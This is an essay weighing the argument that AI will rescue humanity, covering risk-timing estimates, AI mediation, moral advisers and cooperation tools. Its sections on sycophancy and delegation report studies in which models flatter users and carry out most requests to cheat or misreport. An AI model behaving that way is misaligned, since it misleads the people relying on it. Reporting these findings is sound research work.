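In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 1 in 10. Engineered pandemics came next at 1 in 30, while nuclear war and climate change were each about 1 in 1,000. His estimates for everything except AI add up to about 9%, or roughly 0.09% a year.

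Suppose, generously, that AI would end all of these other risks. With *q* at 10%, *r*(1 − *q*) is 0.09% × 0.9, or about 0.08%. A year's delay would then raise the chance of survival if it lowered the risk from AI from 10% to below 9.92%. A reduction of less than 0.08 percentage points would surely be a very disappointing result for a year of extra testing and research.

AI might end only some of the other risks, and it could even increase the largest by helping people engineer a virus. If AI ended half of their total, the delay would have to lower *q* by only 0.04 points.

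Ord's figures are judgements, which he expected to be accurate only to within a factor of about three. His 1 in 10 also allows for the chance that nobody builds such AI this century, so the risk if somebody does is higher. But the threshold stays small even if these figures are too low. With *q* at 20%, it falls from 0.08 to 0.07 points, and with *r* three times as high, it rises to about a quarter of a point.

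Climate change adds almost nothing to this calculation, because Ord thinks it very unlikely to end civilisation. It will kill many people and make many more poorer, which is a good reason to want new technology. But on these numbers, climate change, Hassabis's favourite example, gives people who care only about humanity's survival very little reason to hurry.

### Counting only people alive today

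The case for speed is much stronger for someone who counts only people now alive. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean losing 0.75% of the people alive, on top of the 0.09% risk from other catastrophes. The threshold rises to 0.84% × 0.9, or about 0.76 points, more than nine times as high as before.

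The next table shows how long people should wait before another year of waiting would do more harm than good, if *q* starts at 10% and research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

| What counts | Fall in *q* that justifies the first year | Wait if research removes 5% of the risk a year | Wait if it removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival | 0.08 points | 34 years | 23 years |
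| People alive today, if AI would prevent half of deaths | 0.42 points | 4 years | 8 years |
| People alive today, if AI would prevent all deaths | 0.76 points | None | 3 years |

Nobody knows how quickly research would reduce the risk, so the exact number of years means little. But under the same assumptions about risk and research, there can be reason to wait a generation or not to wait at all, depending on whose interests count.

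Whether someone would want a delay also depends on their age. An American aged 80 has about a 5% chance of dying within a year, so if AI could save them, a purely selfish 80-year-old would want a delay only if it lowered *q* by more than about 4.6 percentage points. For a 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 0.1%, the threshold is about 0.17 points.

This case for speed largely holds even if drug trials are slow. If AI takes 20 years to end most deaths, a year's delay still moves the whole timetable back by a year, unless hospitals and regulators use the time to prepare. The case would weaken more if specialised systems could find most of the cures while researchers built AGI slowly, a possibility Hassabis raised at Stanford, because far fewer people would die while waiting for AGI.

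The argument for haste is also hard to reconcile with Hassabis's complaint about short-termism. It is strongest for people who give no weight to anyone not yet born. Some philosophers defend that position because a person who never exists can't miss anything. But a reader drawn to Hassabis's argument by concern for future generations would have to set that concern aside to use the argument for haste.

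### Bostrom, Jones and the value of a longer life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, chooses to consider only the perspective of people now alive. He argues that building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone now alive will die if it isn't built.

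One of his calculations compares average life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy young adult, they might live for about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise average life expectancy if (1 − *q*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *q* below 97%.

That figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but hardly anyone who wants a pause wants a permanent one. A patient who would accept a risky operation may still prefer to have it next year if the surgeon will be better by then. When Bostrom's models include safety progress, some delay is often best. In many of them, people should develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers may learn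 most about safety once they have the system to study, so a pause at that point could lower *q* the most. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept in return for economic growth. In one of his examples, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it, and they can stop at any time. How much risk they should accept depends on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to them as they get richer.

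Jones finds that if every doubling of income improves people's lives by the same amount, they should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them about 55 times richer but gives them a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, they should stop after between four and five years, with a total risk of about 4%, because more income would then add too little to their lives to justify the risk of dying.

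Jones found that if AI also greatly lowered the death rate, even people who gain little from extra income should accept a total risk of roughly a quarter, because they would be risking years of life to gain more years of life. Radical abundance is therefore a weak reason to take large risks, and cures are a much stronger one. Hassabis hopes for both, but his work on drugs supports the case for speed better than his hopes for free energy and asteroid mining do.

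Ord, Bostrom and Jones reach such different answers mainly because they count different people and different benefits. A *q* of 10% and a *q* of 20% give almost the same threshold, so the best timing depends much less on the size of the risk than on whether people not yet born count, how many deaths AGI would prevent that simpler tools would not, and how much a year of waiting would lower *q*.

That last input depends on cooperation. Suppose a careful lab would build AI with an 8% risk of catastrophe, and a careless rival would build it a few months later with a 12% risk. If both pause for a year and each lowers its risk by one percentage point, the careful lab still finishes first and the risk falls to 7%. If only the careful lab pauses, the rival finishes first and the risk rises to 12%. Without an agreement, a careful lab therefore has a defensible reason to keep racing, and any lab can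 reason the same way if it believes it is the careful one.

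## Whether AI can improve human behaviour itself

In 2018 Hassabis treated better behaviour and better technology as alternatives, which leaves out technology that helps people behave better. If AI could do this, people might improve faster than their past record suggests, which would weaken premise 3.

AI could play at least three roles here. It could mediate between people who disagree, advise individuals, or help people make agreements and check that others keep them.

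### A machine that mediates

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Hassabis's company, built and tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

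1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model uses the opinions to draft a set of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, judging by the opinion that person wrote.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in an election. It shows the leading drafts to the members, who then rank them for real.
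5. Each member privately criticises the winning statement. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the members rank those too.
6. The members choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election in the third and fourth steps contributed most to the machine's success. The election can use a voting method that compares drafts in pairs, which favours compromises. Suppose that in a group of five, two members want to lower the voting age, two want to keep it as it is, and one wants to lower it for local elections only. If the other four all rank the local option second, it beats each alternative by three votes to two, although only one member ranks it first.

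The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one of them, a member of each group acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a good diplomat.

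Tessler and colleagues also measured whether people's opinions moved closer together. They subtracted the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scored 60 points (80 − 20). After mediation, the average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals about one such switch in every five discussions. The score did not change in a comparison experiment where people only read and rated one another's opinions. It did seem to rise when a human mediator had written the winning statement, so the method of mediation may matter more than whether a machine does it.

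The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

The statements reflected minority views as well as majority ones. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and the first statements gave their views a weight of 29%. That weight rose to 36% in the revised statements, presumably because people in the minority had more to criticise.

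These are good results for an hour or so of writing, but the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. A selfish neighbour could sincerely endorse a statement that everyone should help pay for the flood wall and still be 7 better off by not paying. Mediation can solve the problem only where people disagree because they misunderstand one another, or where they would contribute if they knew others were willing. The climate survey suggests such people are common.

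The machine does not check facts either, so a badly informed group may get a badly informed statement. Some critics also object to its aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not want people to organise discussion around consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes a disagreement fairly.

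Getting people to take part may be harder. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that the machine saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read and write. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them, though people who haven't taken part seem less likely to change their minds.

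Simpler software has already had some influence on policy. In 2015 Taiwan's government used Pol.is, a website that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, to find where people agreed on how to regulate Uber. Officials had promised to take the results seriously, which probably mattered at least as much as the software.

### A machine that advises

Julian Savulescu, who with Persson doubted that moral education could improve people quickly enough, has also proposed using AI to improve moral decisions. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts from the philosopher Roderick Firth's idea of an ideal observer, who judges consistently and without self-interest or strong emotion. The proposed adviser would share these qualities but take account of the user's own principles. If someone who believes that animals should not suffer asked which eggs to buy,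 it might compare conditions on the farms and recommend a brand.

An adviser of this kind could make people's actions fit their values better, which would be an improvement for the many people who care about something but forget it when they shop. But it could also help a selfish person act selfishly more consistently. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values change and that people often can't say what their values are, so an adviser that treats values as fixed may hold its user to opinions they no longer have.

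Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant that asks questions instead, as Socrates did. Lara explains in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that the aim is to make people better at judging for themselves. If a user says that a poor country's floods are not her problem, the assistant might ask whether her country's emissions contributed to them, and whether she would accept the same excuse from a neighbour. According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, the assistant would check facts, concepts and logic, remind users of their limitations and advise them on carrying out their decisions. It would also judge whether their conclusions were ethically plausible, so even this assistant would need some moral views of its own.

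Both proposals are mainly philosophical. The best evidence that talking to AI can change people's minds concerns factual beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model the researchers had told to argue against it, while others discussed something unrelated. After three rounds, which took about eight minutes, the first group's belief in the theory had fallen by about 20% on average, and it was still lower two months later.

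In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers of problems with it. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The number of people in the main analyses fell from 2,190 to 2,044, but the effect is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two of their own experiments.

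Later studies have found similar effects. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested 955 people and found that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or an expert. The facts therefore seem to account for most of the effect. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, persuaded Republicans to be less confident in their claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election.

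The same method can also make people's beliefs worse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 14 when it argued in favour. Ordinary GPT-4o was almost as persuasive in both directions. Participants thought the arguments for the theory were better and contained more new information.

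Very large changes of mind, however, were more common when the AI argued against the theory than when it argued for it, and a later correction more than reversed the increase in belief. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate information, arguing against the theory still lowered belief by 11 points, but arguing for it raised belief by only about 5. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. AI can therefore give honest advice, but only if someone chooses to make it honest.

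### Advice that people like too much

Companies have a reason to make AI advisers that flatter users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 stories from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every story, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

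Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects in three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants either imagined themselves in one of these quarrels or discussed one from their own lives. Some received flattering replies from an AI, and others more critical ones.

| Experiment | People | Change in feeling "in the right" after flattery | Change in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
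| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The most realistic experiment produced the smallest effects. They are still worrying, because an apology often depends on a small change of mind and many people now ask AI for advice about relationships. In an exploratory analysis in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be one cause of the effects.

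The experiments compared flattering AI with critical AI, but did not compare either with using no AI. They therefore show that the kind of AI advice affects people's willingness to apologise, but can't show whether asking AI for advice makes people less willing to apologise than not asking. They also measured only what people said they would do, not whether they apologised.

Participants thought the flattering replies were better, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that made its chatbot more critical could therefore lose customers to one that did not, even if everyone would be better off with honest chatbots. This is another collective action problem, and AI can't easily solve it with good advice, because the people who most need the advice can choose a chatbot that agrees with them.

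### Making and checking agreements

The third role, helping people cooperate, doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind. In 2020 Allan Dafoe and seven colleagues, several of them at DeepMind, proposed a field of research called cooperative AI. They wanted AI systems that could help people and other machines understand one another, communicate, make believable commitments and build institutions.

Commitment is the most useful of these for the ten neighbours with the flood wall. Suppose each hands the decision to a software agent with the instruction, "Pay if the other nine agents have this same instruction, and otherwise don't." If all ten do this, everyone pays and each gains 20. A neighbour who gives a different instruction can't gain 27 at the others' expense, because the other agents then won't pay. So even a selfish neighbour does best by joining. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz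 worked out the theory behind such conditional programs in 2004.

The treaty among ten countries failed because nobody would believe a threat to abandon it if any country refused to join. AI agents that could not reverse their decisions would make that threat believable. But their owners could probably switch them off, and a country that expected the other nine to do so would still refuse to join.

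*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* offers some laboratory evidence. Players had to contribute enough money as a group or risk losing what they had left. Groups succeeded more often when their members delegated the whole game to artificial agents at the start than when they played for themselves. Delegating may have worked as a commitment, because players could not give in to temptation halfway through or stop contributing when they felt betrayed. The benefit was smaller when people and agents played together, and the study cites earlier research in which people behaved more selfishly towards computer players.

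AI can also help check whether others are keeping an agreement. A limit on fishing catches, for example, is of little use if ships can exceed it unseen. In 2024 researchers working with the non-profit Global Fishing Watch used AI to find vessels in satellite images, and estimated that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Many of these vessels were breaking no law, but governments can now see where to check.

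With better checking, a milder penalty is enough. If AI helped catch half of the neighbours who don't pay for their wall, instead of one in sixteen, the fine needed would fall from just over 112 to just over 14.

AI companies could use similar checks on one another. In the example from the last section, each lab would hold back if it were sure that its rival was doing the same. An AI inspector might examine both labs' records and report only whether they had kept to an agreed limit, so neither lab would have to reveal its trade secrets to the other. Both would have to trust the inspector, though, and a lab that suspected its rival of tampering with the inspector would not be reassured.

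Delegating decisions to AI can also make dishonesty easier. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, report 13 experiments. In the first two, people saw ten rolls of a die and earned a cent for each point they reported, so lying about every roll could bring in 25 extra cents. Some reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine do it. The proportion who were honest depended on how they gave the machine its instructions:

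- 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.
- About 75% were honest when they had to write out exactly what the machine should report.
- About 50% were honest when they chose examples for the machine to learn from.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

People apparently find it easier to cheat when they don't have to put the lie into words. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, but they did not clearly ask for more of it from machines than from other people. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to declare 83% of the income and people to declare 85%.

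The larger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. Human agents carried out about 25–40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they were paid to comply, while language models carried out about 60–95%. A firm ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, stopped most of the models' cheating in the die game. General reminders about honesty worked much less well on the newer models.

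Köbis and colleagues tested models that are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The effect of the dial is harder to dismiss, because it came from the people who set the dial. An agent that negotiates for a company will usually have a goal such as "get the best price", which is much more like a dial setting than a list of exact rules. If both sides delegate this way, deception can occur without either side deciding to deceive the other.

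### From small groups to states

Nearly all of these experiments involved individuals or small groups, while Hassabis was pessimistic about geopolitics. The gains would extend to relations between states only if several other conditions were met.

Governments would have to give a mediator honest information. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had little reason to lie about their opinions, but a diplomat who admits the least her country would accept may get no more than that. A private mediator could help, because each side could tell it things they would not tell the other side. Governments would be more willing to confide in the machine if they were sure its owner could not read what they told it.

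They would also have to agree on whose machine to use. China is unlikely to let an American company's model draft a treaty on AI, and the United States would have the same objection to a Chinese one. The two governments could perhaps build a machine together, or each run its own and use only the drafts that both machines recommended. Either arrangement would require the governments to already have some of the trust that the machine is supposed to create.

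Better-informed citizens would have to affect what governments do. Most people already want their governments to do more about climate change, so changing opinion further might achieve little. Mediation could do more in a dispute where leaders want a compromise but fear that voters would reject it, because an assembly might show them that voters would accept it.

Finally, states would have to use AI to cooperate more than they used it against each other. A government can use the same technology to correct false beliefs at home and to spread them abroad. Checking agreements looks the most promising of the three roles, because it can work between governments that dislike and distrust each other. From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to monitor their nuclear arms agreements, and neither had to become more generous first.

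Even so, better checking would help only if countries had a reason to comply once they knew others could see what they were doing. They are more likely to have such a reason in an AI race than on climate change.

### Who decides what counts as better

An AI that improves behaviour has to use some standard of improvement. Accuracy is a fairly easy standard to apply to conspiracy theories. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues as false, so moving people away from them usually made their beliefs more accurate. It's much harder to say whether someone's views on abortion or immigration have improved. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that plans for machines as moral experts assume that moral expertise exists, which philosophers dispute.

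A mediator also needs a standard for choosing between statements, even if it has no opinion on the question under discussion. Suppose five people score two statements out of ten. Four give the first a 9 and the fifth gives it a 1, while all five give the second a 6. A mediator that adds up scores will choose the first, by 37 to 30, but one that protects the least satisfied person will choose the second. DeepMind's researchers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier system. They later adopted rankings, partly because people can gain an advantage by exaggerating their scores when the scores are added up.

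Tessler and colleagues say that the Habermas Machine's designers could adjust the voting rule to give minorities more influence. This makes the choice of rule visible, but it doesn't determine who should make it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a public record for such systems, and its example for the Habermas Machine includes human oversight to keep the process fair. An elected parliament or a citizens' assembly could choose the rule, but its members would first have to agree on one, either without the machine or with a machine whose rule somebody else had already chosen.

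## What may be lost by leaving moral progress to machines

A parliament that chooses the voting rule for an AI mediator is still making a moral decision itself. On the strongest reading of Hassabis's argument, AI would replace moral and political progress, so people could leave even decisions like this to it. He has not claimed this, but people may infer something like it from the promise that AI will come to the rescue.

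One objection is that people who expect AI to solve their problems may do less to solve them in the meantime. Another is that some good things may exist only if people achieve them themselves, so something would be missing even if AI solved the problems perfectly.

### Whether hope makes people do less

In *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014), Meijers and Rutjens tested the objection about consequences as it applies to science in general. An earlier version of the paper, in Rutjens's thesis *Start making sense* (2012), describes four small experiments. In one, 41 students read one of two invented newspaper articles. The first described rapid progress against HIV, cancer and climate change. The second described similar advances but added that they were not yet enough. On an imaginary shopping trip afterwards, students who had read the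 first article chose an average of 2.0 organic products out of six, compared with 3.1 in the other group.

In another experiment, 84 people read the same articles and then imagined running a factory with expensive pollution filters. Readers of the hopeful article ran the filters 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other readers. But the difference disappeared among participants who had first described a recent event they had full control over.

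Meijers and Rutjens think people who trust science feel less need to act. In their account, people want the world to feel orderly, and they can get that feeling either by trusting science to keep things under control or by doing something themselves.

The evidence is fairly weak. The shopping result narrowly missed statistical significance, and nobody spent real money. In the thesis version, no group read a neutral article, so it is unclear whether the hopeful article discouraged people or the more sceptical one encouraged them.

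Larger experiments have tested a similar worry about solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Voters who hear that scientists can do this may care less about cutting emissions. Researchers call the worry "moral hazard", a term from insurance, where someone insured against fire may be less careful with candles.

Most of the recent experiments have found no such effect. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,509 Americans for *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*. People who read a short, balanced description of a plan to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere supported eight climate policies about as strongly as people who had not read it. The readers were also less confident than the non-readers that technology could solve global warming without large cuts in emissions.

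Those participants only stated their opinions, but Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) also measured what people did. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, they gave 2,284 Americans the chance to donate to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. Information about geoengineering had no significant effect on either. An experiment on Facebook with about 340,000 people also found little effect in either direction, except when the message or the messenger was extreme.

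Some studies have found the opposite of moral hazard. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found that Americans who learned about geoengineering were more likely to support a carbon tax. Antoan and colleagues warn that this result may be biased because the main analysis adjusted for answers people gave after reading the information. But the result is plausible, since people may conclude that climate change is serious if scientists are seriously considering spraying sulphuric acid into the sky.

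The way a remedy is described seems to affect how people respond to it. Antoan and colleagues describe an earlier American experiment in which a very optimistic account, suggesting that people "wouldn't have to do much more", reduced support for cutting emissions, while a more moderate account did not. Hassabis's comparison of AI to the cavalry is closer to the optimistic account, but he also warns about building AI safely, which is closer to the moderate one.

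The evidence is more mixed on carbon removal, or taking carbon dioxide out of the air. One American study suggests that learning about it can reduce support for cutting emissions by making climate change seem less threatening, an effect known as moral hazard. In *Perceptions and communication*, Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 recent papers on public attitudes to carbon removal and found mixed evidence on how much moral hazard shapes those attitudes.

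Governments may be more likely than the public to put off cutting emissions because they expect technology to help later. A government can include future carbon removal in its climate plan and then allow more emissions now. Markusson and von Rothkirch (2026) cite estimates that such delays could cause warming to exceed the 1.5°C limit by a further 0.3–1.5°C. The range is very wide, but because governments may delay in this way, surveys of voters can't settle whether the promise of future technology weakens action now.

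These findings are only analogies for AI. No experiment seems to have tested directly whether promises about AI make people do less about climate change or any other large problem. *Conditional Values* (2026), which compared attitudes in many countries, found that belief in the benefits of science was the most consistent predictor of favourable views of AI, so the findings on science are somewhat more relevant. Geoengineering may be a poorer comparison, because the remedy itself alarms people, whereas a cure for cancer or cheap clean energy sounds entirely welcome.

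Two recent works on AI address related questions, but neither tests what is lost when moral progress is left to machines. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments on how people choose when they believe an AI has predicted their choice. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, warns that presenting AI as a cure-all can divert money, research and political attention from other solutions. That is a reasonable expert opinion, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

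### When it is reasonable to wait

Doing less because help may be coming isn't always a mistake. Suppose a town can spend 30 on a flood wall that would prevent damage of 100. An inventor is working on a pump that would prevent the damage at no cost to the town, and there is a probability *p* that it will be ready in time. Without the wall, the average damage is 100 × (1 − *p*), so building is worthwhile only if

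30 < 100 × (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be below 70%. If the pump really has an 80% chance of being ready, the town should save its money. But if the true chance is 50% and the townspeople believe it is 80%, they won't build, and they will lose 50 on average instead of 30.

The objection is therefore strongest against exaggerated hope. Hassabis's argument carries some risk of exaggeration because it gives people two reasons to stop trying: AI will probably succeed, and their own efforts to cooperate will probably fail. Both could be true, but believing the second may help make it true, since many people will contribute only if they expect others to. Schmidt drew the practical conclusion more openly than Hassabis has, preferring to bet on AI rather than constrain it.

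### Google's climate targets

Google, DeepMind's owner, has had trouble meeting its own climate targets. It pledged to halve emissions from its operations and part of its supply chain between 2019 and 2030, a pledge it described as "intentionally aspirational", according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. ESG Dive reports that in 2025 these emissions were 81% above their 2019 level. To meet the pledge, Google would have to cut them by 72% from the 2025 level in five years.

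Google's emissions rose by 18% in 2025, the largest annual increase it has reported, and its electricity use rose by 37%, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Most of the increase in emissions came from making chips, servers and other AI hardware. Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), announced in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that emissions from the company's own operations fell by 2%.

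The figures don't show that Google stopped trying because it expected AI to solve the problem. Customers pay for AI, which is a simpler reason for Google to build data centres. The company also blamed the slow development of power grids. Google is still trying. In its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026), it says it signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts of clean energy in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. It estimates that its emissions would have been about five times higher without such measures.

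Google also estimates that nine of its products, including smart thermostats and fuel-saving routes on Google Maps, helped other people cut emissions by 41 million tonnes in 2025. That is well above the emissions Google reports for itself. But the estimate depends on what those people would have done otherwise, and not all of the products are AI.

Google promises in the report that the growth of AI won't become "a rationale for lowering our environmental standards", so it evidently recognises the danger. To find out whether optimism about AI has affected its decisions, one would need to know how many data centres it would have built, and how much clean energy it would have bought, if its managers had expected AI to do nothing for the climate.

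### Goods that people have to achieve themselves

Suppose a man has insulted his sister, and an AI system sends her a well-written apology in his name without his knowledge. She may feel better until she learns that he didn't send it. Then she will probably feel that he hasn't apologised, because an apology requires him to recognise what he did.

Moral progress may include many goods of this kind. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), gives one of the fullest arguments for this view. Her case can be set out in five premises:

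1. Today's AI systems learn from records of what people have said and done, so they mostly reflect the values of the past, as a mirror reflects whatever is in front of it.
2. The values that dominate those records helped to cause problems such as climate change.
3. People therefore need to develop better values, and can't simply look them up in the records.
4. People develop better values by making difficult choices themselves, much as they learn a craft by practising it.
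5. If they leave those choices to AI, they will get less practice and become worse at making them.

Vallor concludes that people who rely on AI for moral progress are likely to repeat the values they need to change, and to become less able to change them. She borrows the idea behind the fourth premise from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that humans have no fixed nature and have to make themselves through their choices. She wants people to build more technology for purposes such as care and repair.

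The first premise is the easiest to dispute. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but it also played moves that hardly any expert would have considered. A defender of Vallor can answer that a Go program can discover that a strange move is good because the game has a winner, whereas ethics has no such measure of success. But the records also contain more than the dominant values, since they include the speeches of abolitionists as well as the accounts of slaveholders. An AI system could draw attention to a neglected argument in them, and human reformers learn from the past in much the same way.

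The fifth premise is more convincing for some uses of AI than for others. A judge who always accepts a machine's recommendations may well lose the ability to judge, but a doctor who prescribes a drug that AI discovered makes the same moral choices as before. Vallor's argument therefore counts against letting AI decide what is right, but hardly at all against the scientific tools Hassabis usually has in mind.

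### Recipients instead of agents

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, is more concerned with what people would have left to do than with the values in AI systems. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019), he uses a standard distinction between moral agents, who can act responsibly, and moral patients, who can be helped or harmed. Adults are normally both, while a newborn is only a patient.

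Danaher argues that people remain agents only if they have both the ability and the willingness to act. He thinks intelligent machines could weaken both by taking over more and more of what people now do for themselves and one another. Machines could have this effect even if they were harmless and did everything well. This would matter greatly to a liberal democracy, which assumes that citizens can take responsibility for their own lives and for how their country is run.

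The die-rolling experiments already provide some evidence about people's willingness. Many participants let a machine cheat for them, and some had apparently stopped feeling responsible for the result.

But machines can also give people more opportunity to act. If someone installs a pump, a woman who spends four hours a day carrying water gains time to run a business or stand for the village council. A drug that cures a bedridden man lets him do much more. So it matters what machines take over and what people are then free to do. Danaher's worry is much more serious if AI also takes over the work of the council.

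### The Catholic critique

The Catholic Church's criticism covers more than AI. In the encyclical *Laudato si'*, a letter on the environment addressed to everyone on the planet, Pope Francis (2015) was grateful that technology had "remedied countless evils". But he objected to what he called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating the whole world as something to control and every problem as a technical one. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) applies this criticism to AI. Together, the two documents support the following argument:

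1. Genuine progress requires greater justice and fraternity, which are worth more than technical advances.
2. Only human beings are moral agents, so a machine can't be just or take responsibility on their behalf.
3. Environmental damage, poverty and hunger are connected, because they partly have the same causes in how people treat nature and one another.
4. A separate technical remedy for each problem leaves those causes in place and may hide them.

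So technical remedies alone can't amount to genuine progress. Nonbelievers can accept much of this, although the Church bases human dignity on the belief that God created people in his image. The second premise could also become harder to defend if AI systems developed something like a conscience, which the Vatican thinks a machine can't have.

The third premise doesn't apply to everything on Hassabis's list. Greed and indifference help to explain why people go hungry in a world with enough food, but not why people get Alzheimer's. Even for the environment, a fairly narrow remedy sometimes solves most of a problem. Countries phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for example, without the wide cultural change that Francis wanted.

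Francis also criticised the idea of unlimited growth, which he said was based on the "lie" that the earth's goods are infinite. This criticism directly challenges radical abundance. Hassabis could reply that fusion and asteroid mining would greatly increase the supply. Francis would probably have answered that people who always want more can exhaust a larger supply too, as Hardin's herdsmen would exhaust a larger pasture.

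The Church has continued to take an interest in AI since Pope Francis died in April 2025. His successor, Leo XIV, was elected in May and told the cardinals two days later that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the Industrial Revolution with an encyclical on workers in 1891, and Leo XIV thought AI posed similar challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

### A machine that ends a famine

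In a hypothetical country with enough grain for everyone, the government sends most of it to regions that support the ruling party, and 500 people starve to death every day in the other regions. Fairer politics could have prevented these deaths. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy, because a government that must face voters and a free press has good reason to prevent one.

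Now suppose an AI system invents a machine that makes food from air, water and sunlight. Small drones deliver the food to every household, and the army can't stop them. The famine ends within a week, but the government stays in power and the grain still goes to its supporters.

Nobody should refuse the machine on behalf of the people who are starving, because letting them die to give others a chance to become more just would itself be a serious injustice. Those who would gain that chance are mostly the officials and their comfortable supporters. At 500 deaths a day, about 90,000 hungry people would die if political reform took another six months.

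None of the critics asks for this. *Laudato si'* accepts financial help for the poor as a provisional response to urgent need, but says the aim should be for them to live with dignity through their own work. Vallor and Danaher could accept the food too. Their arguments are reasons to keep working for fairer politics after the machine arrives.

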